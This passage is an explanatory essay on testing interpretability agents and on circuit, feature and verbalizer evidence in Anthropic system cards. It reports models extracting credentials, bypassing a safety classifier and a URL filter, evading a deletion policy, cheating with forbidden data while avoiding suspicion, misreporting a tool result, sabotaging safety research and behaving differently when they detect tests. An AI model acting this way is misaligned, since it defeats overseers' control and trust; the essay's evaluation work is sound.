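The first hypotheses were usually reasonable. On the sample of 17 parts, hypotheses from the three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2 for how well they followed from the observations. The tests of those hypotheses were weaker. Raters scored GPT-5.4's test plans highest at 1.71, followed by Gemini's at 1.41 and Claude's at 1.24. However, almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, mostly because of ordinary programming errors.

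A sound test checks the specific claim made about a component. For the program that counts "x", one agent proposed that the first MLP marks whether a token is "x". It planned to patch activations from "x" tokens into other tokens and vice versa, and to check that the output changed as if the tokens had been swapped. In another task, where the model labels words as spam, the agent proposed that an MLP combines patterns from earlier words. It planned to replace some of the MLP's activations and see whether performance fell. A fall would show that the MLP matters, but not that it combines patterns. The MLP actually only recognises individual spam words.

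Removing the validation step lowered the role description scores by one to seven percentage points, depending on the model. The step is supposed to separate correct explanations from merely plausible ones, and its small benefit is consistent with the evidence that many tests were incomplete or never ran. When the agent ran out of attempts, it kept its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, which a reader who saw only the final text could mistake for a tested result.

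Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers, which Llama-3-8B had learned in ordinary training. The circuit has ten parts, including some that look important but have little effect when ablated. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had the best role descriptions on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often took a signal that accompanied the answer as evidence that the part caused the answer. This is only one circuit, but the change in ranking is a reason not to choose an agent for real models by its score on small ones.

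### When the answer key is a published paper

Researchers could instead check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as published studies of real models. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this with six circuits, including the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, chose its own experiments and averaged 14 tool calls for each part. Its explanations often matched the experts', but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in one go.

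Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When asked, Claude could list the GPT-2 circuit's heads and their roles without any experiments. It did not mention this knowledge while analysing the circuit, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed the problem. For another circuit, which tracks the box each object is in, Claude did not recall the paper but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

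To test how much the system relied on the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones. For example, if the true value of a measurement is 0.8 and the shuffled value is 0.1, a half-and-half mixture gives 0.45. Accuracy on the GPT-2 circuit barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the system was not simply repeating the paper from memory. The stable accuracy below 70% could mean that the system used memory to make up for the damaged evidence, or that the real pattern was still detectable through the noise.

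The published answers have problems too. One study described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent did not find this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The agent would lose marks for noticing this if it were scored against the published label.

### Checking groups by exchanging their members

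Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. For each pair of heads, they exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, those that determine what the heads copy. They measure how much each exchange changes the next-token probabilities and use the average as the distance between the two heads.

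A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

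Across five tasks, the experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged better than random but below the experts' on every task. Results varied a lot between runs, and on three tasks the agent's best run scored higher than the experts. Groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the experts', except on one task in Pythia, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

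The expert scores are low for groups whose members supposedly share a function. This could be because heads in different layers receive different inputs, so swapping their weights can break both even if they play similar roles. The test can also make heads with different functions look alike, because swapping two heads that hardly affect the output changes little.

The silhouette score, like a faithfulness score, doesn't depend on the labels. For the two heads in layer 20 of Model M, the test could show whether they are interchangeable, but not that what they have in common is reading the refusal direction.

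### From small programs to refusal

The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have two parts on average and at most ten. Each implements a task with an exact answer, such as counting or sorting, and the agent is given the correct list of parts at the start. An agent explaining refusal would start with a list that may omit important parts, and would have to test its explanation against outcomes that are hard to score.

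The benchmark models should also have few backups like those in GPT-2 Small, because their training penalises contributions from outside the circuit. If ablating a part changes nothing, an agent could be right to call that part irrelevant in an InterpBench model but wrong to do so in a chatbot. The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B did contain redundant heads, and the agents gave between one and eight correct descriptions there.

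Poor results on small models are therefore more informative than good ones. If an agent can't design a test that separates recognising spam words from combining them, there is little reason to trust its account of how a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A high score would not show whether the agent could cope with thousands of parts, backups and an incomplete circuit.

Memory is a particular risk for refusal, because the refusal direction is well known. An agent that has read about it could write a plausible summary of refusal in almost any chatbot, including the claim that some neurons write the direction and some heads read it. Researchers could check for this by giving the agent shuffled results, as Haklay and colleagues did, or results from a different behaviour. If the agent still produced the same summary, the experiments had not determined its content.

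A chatbot with a refusal circuit built in by researchers would provide a better answer key. The backdoor that Yu and colleagues planted in Llama comes close, but ordinary training determined which parts of the model implemented it. In principle, researchers could use InterpBench's training method to assign the steps of a simple refusal rule to chosen heads and MLPs in a small model, along with a backup for one of them. They could then check whether an agent's description included the backup.

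## Circuit evidence in safety assessments of deployed models

Developers can use internal evidence to assess the models they release, even though they have no ground truth to check it against. Anthropic reports such evidence in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The 2026 cards make many claims about what a model represents internally, but few of those claims are based on a traced circuit.

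### Two traced circuits in Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes two cases in which researchers traced an attribution graph. In the first, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was lying.

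The graph suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and that two routes influenced which number it gave. One started from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result, and the other from an "ends in 91" feature on the question. The second route determined the output, and Anthropic concludes that the model was drawing on its earlier calculation rather than intentionally deceiving the user.

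This case shows why tracing a circuit can be worthwhile, because reading the features alone had pointed to a different explanation. But the graph explains only where the number 491 came from, not why the model falsely claimed that the tool had produced it. A model hiding the discrepancy would have needed the same number. Anthropic describes no intervention on either route. Deception features also became active after the model wrote 491, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards.

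The second graph concerned a maths problem from training. The model repeatedly calculated that the answer was 24, then wrote 48. The graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem, which suggests that it had memorised the wrong answer. A faulty label had rewarded the model for answering 48 in training, which independently supports this explanation.

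Neither graph explains a refusal. For the two safety findings that follow, Anthropic read or steered features and directions, or had a model describe activations in words, but did not trace a circuit.

### Signs that a model knows it is breaking a rule

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Early versions sometimes went far beyond what users had asked for. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign the change. It searched the system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

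Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview examines such episodes with a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A feature related to security risks and data leaks became active during the search for tokens. Another, for unsafe or risky code, peaked when the model suggested reading the program's memory. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe an activation in words, and its descriptions included "a secret exfiltration mechanism".

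*Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, quotes the card's introduction, according to which the active features indicate that early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The card's detailed analysis of the token search is more cautious. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, only that it represented them as possibly unsafe or as crossing boundaries.

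In another episode, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting, and the model tried to get round the block. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the evasion, but not that the model "thinks circumvention is wrong". The introduction appears to count this episode among the deceptive ones.

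Other cases fit the stronger claim better. In one, researchers told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote an overly broad search that accidentally returned the answer, then submitted it and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared, so the earlier part of the transcript serves as a baseline. However, the model also wrote that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so its text already showed most of what the features showed.

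The researchers then steered the model along the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Suppressing the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification led to refusals. An auditor who sees this feature active therefore can't tell whether it is making a harmful action more or less likely.

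Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that at high strength the disapproval engages "a guilt/refusal circuit", but nobody traced this circuit. The supporting evidence is that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length lies along any one of them.

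Steering along emotion directions had a less intuitive effect. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while the frustration and paranoia directions had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the positive emotions were also more active just before destructive actions. The agreement between the two results is stronger evidence than feature readings alone, but it doesn't identify which parts of the model connect an emotion direction to the action.

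### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues published the natural language autoencoder, which adds a check to the idea of a verbalizer. One model, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a text. A second model, $R$, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) = \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; R(\text{text}) = \hat h$$

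The smaller the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$, the more of the activation the text has preserved. The models can learn without examples of correct descriptions, and the description they produce can be a whole sentence, whereas a learned feature has only a short label.

A text can reconstruct an activation well and still contain false details or omit important ones. Suppose an activation is $(7, 1)$, where the first entry represents a question about a refund and the second represents suspicion that the conversation is a test. $V$ writes, "A customer in Ohio wants a refund for a lamp", and $R$ rebuilds $(7, 0)$. The squared error is 1 and the squared length of the activation is 50, so the reconstruction preserves 98% of the squared length. $V$ invented Ohio and the lamp, but these details don't increase the error if $R$ has learned to ignore them. The text also omits the suspicion, which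 might determine what the model does next.

One remedy is to delete each sentence in turn and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. Even then, a sentence can help for a reason other than its plain meaning. If the two models are trained together, "Ohio" could become a code for something unrelated that $R$ can decode.

The Opus 4.6 card includes a real example of such mixed accuracy, from an earlier kind of verbalizer called an activation oracle. Anthropic applied the oracle to the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first line of a rhyming couplet. The resulting description correctly predicted a rabbit, but it misquoted the line and included a guess that the text came from a website dating from about 2015 to 2020.

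Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several token positions. This filters out isolated inventions, but nearby activations share much of the same context, so the verbalizer can repeat a mistake across them. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file, and about 10% of the descriptions mentioned a grader, although the model never wrote about one. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders, but Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. However, the prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from making tests pass, so the descriptions could reflect the prompt.

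Auditing games are a better test because the researchers already know the answer. They train a model to have a hidden objective, and an auditor tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in under 3% without them. The autoencoders' descriptions therefore contain useful information, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

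Finding nothing in such an audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that an audit detects a hidden objective 15% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still $0.085/(0.085 + 0.9)$, or 8.6%.

Anthropic has since used the method to look for problems in new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes the procedure. Probes flagged transcripts from training, and another Claude model then examined the worrying ones for mismatches between the new model's stated reasoning and the descriptions of its activations.

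In one case, the instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected a web address. Mythos 5 wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, but it split the address into fragments that the filter would miss. The description of its activations was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Since this is also what the code does, the description doesn't show that the model considered the trick forbidden.

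Anthropic goes further in the card's summary, where it discusses reckless or destructive actions and concludes that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". In the detailed section, Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented content and don't by themselves establish that the model is reasoning about a concept or acting on it. The descriptions alone therefore support only the claim that the model associates such actions with breaking a rule.

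Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists recurring themes in the descriptions, including user consent that was never given and awareness that an action is destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for. In one transcript, the model worked around a policy that blocked it from deleting rows from a live database. The descriptions just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had approved.

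These two themes have different implications for safety, because a model that knowingly exceeds its permission needs a different remedy from one that wrongly believes it has permission. The verbalizer may also have invented the approval. To distinguish a mistaken belief from an invented approval, researchers could find a direction for user approval, remove it just before the deletion, and see whether the model stopped to ask.

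The examples don't show how often such cases occur. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the Opus 5 transcripts as concerning, and the investigator had been told to find mismatches. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. If researchers monitored 100 independent features this way, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, so the examples a reader sees depend on the later filtering.

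### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

If a model can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 for this reason. Anthropic quotes Apollo as saying that an early version of the model often mentioned being tested, and that learning much about the model's alignment would have required substantial further experiments.

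A model can also represent that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, but in under 1% of real use. Anthropic applied its verbalizer to Mythos Preview at the start of each turn the model took in simulated safety audits. Anthropic found some form of test awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions, it found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%.

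The rate of test awareness depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. Awareness appeared in 7.6% of audit turns, but 28.7% of distinct conversations contained at least some unspoken awareness. The audits are also an uneven comparison with real use because they included dramatic scenarios, such as a customer trying to buy enriched uranium, and a verbalizer might describe any such conversation as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes real use. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

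To test whether awareness of being tested affects Opus 4.6's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it using four directions built from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average size of an activation in the middle layer. For controls, they built directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

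They repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new directions:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Directions suppressed | 4 | 3 |
| Directions that moderately raised misbehaviour in audits | 1 | 3 |
| Largest increases | Helping with misuse, following harmful system prompts | Helping with misuse |
| Misbehaviour compared with other, unsteered models | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

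In both cards, Anthropic concludes overall that suppression "led to modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The evidence matches this claim. Steering with the irrelevant directions had little effect, so the increases don't come from steering in general. In Opus 4.6, rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero in separate tests. In Mythos Preview, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering.

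The reason misbehaviour rose is less clear. Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A direction that contrasts tests with ordinary conversation could then include a general suspicion of the user, and removing it would make the model more trusting. The largest increases were in helping with misuse, as expected under this explanation. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same direction on harmful requests that look completely real. If compliance rose just as much there, the direction would matter for detecting misuse, and the audits might not have overstated the model's safety.

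The near-zero results are also inconclusive, because suppression was incomplete. On the blackmail test, the activation oracle still detected frequent unspoken awareness after steering. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any token showed awareness. If the oracle gave a false alarm on 1% of tokens, this rule would flag about 40% of transcripts that contained no awareness.

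The effect may also differ between models. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a news summary, reports that suppressing test awareness raised deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

### Outside criticism and what outsiders can check

The strongest external statement on test awareness appears in one of Anthropic's cards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 for sabotage of safety research. In 2 of 1,482 samples, the model actively continued sabotage that was already under way. But when the institute showed it pairs made up of a real transcript and a synthetic copy, the model identified the real one 95% of the time. The institute says in the statement that it cannot be confident that good results represent behaviour in real use, because the model may recognise the test and act on that without saying so.

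*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, makes three criticisms of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in May. The first is that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. The second is that Anthropic underestimates test awareness. The third is that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The post argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

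Natural language autoencoders partly address the first criticism, since they can reveal what the model left out of its text, but they make the third more pressing. In the Opus 5 analysis, Claude investigated the descriptions and grouped the findings, although people reviewed the result. If Claude models tend to interpret ambiguous scenes as safety tests, the investigator could miss a verbalizer's mistake that a different kind of model would flag.

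Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in detail, supported the release of Opus 4.6 but argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Other developers may disclose less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card, which withheld some results, with Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which gave only a brief overview of its tests and withheld many results.

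Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can repeat many of the behavioural tests, but not the internal ones. Without the weights or access to activations, they can't trace circuits beyond the ones Anthropic traced. They also can't check whether a feature called "strategic manipulation" is active in harmless planning too, whether steering along random features has the same effect, or how the verbalizer describes the tokens that a figure leaves out.

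They also cannot check whether a finding applies to the model on sale. Anthropic ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on various early versions, and took most of the Opus 5 activations from an early snapshot. This could matter a lot, because Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training. New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed the Opus 5 card by less than six weeks, and *Claude Fable 5.2* refers to another card.

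Anthropic could allow some of these checks without releasing weights. It could publish every description from a random sample of transcripts, including ordinary ones, or let an outside auditor choose prompts and control directions for experiments run by its own staff. An auditor could then measure how often rule-breaking appears in the descriptions when the model is doing nothing wrong.
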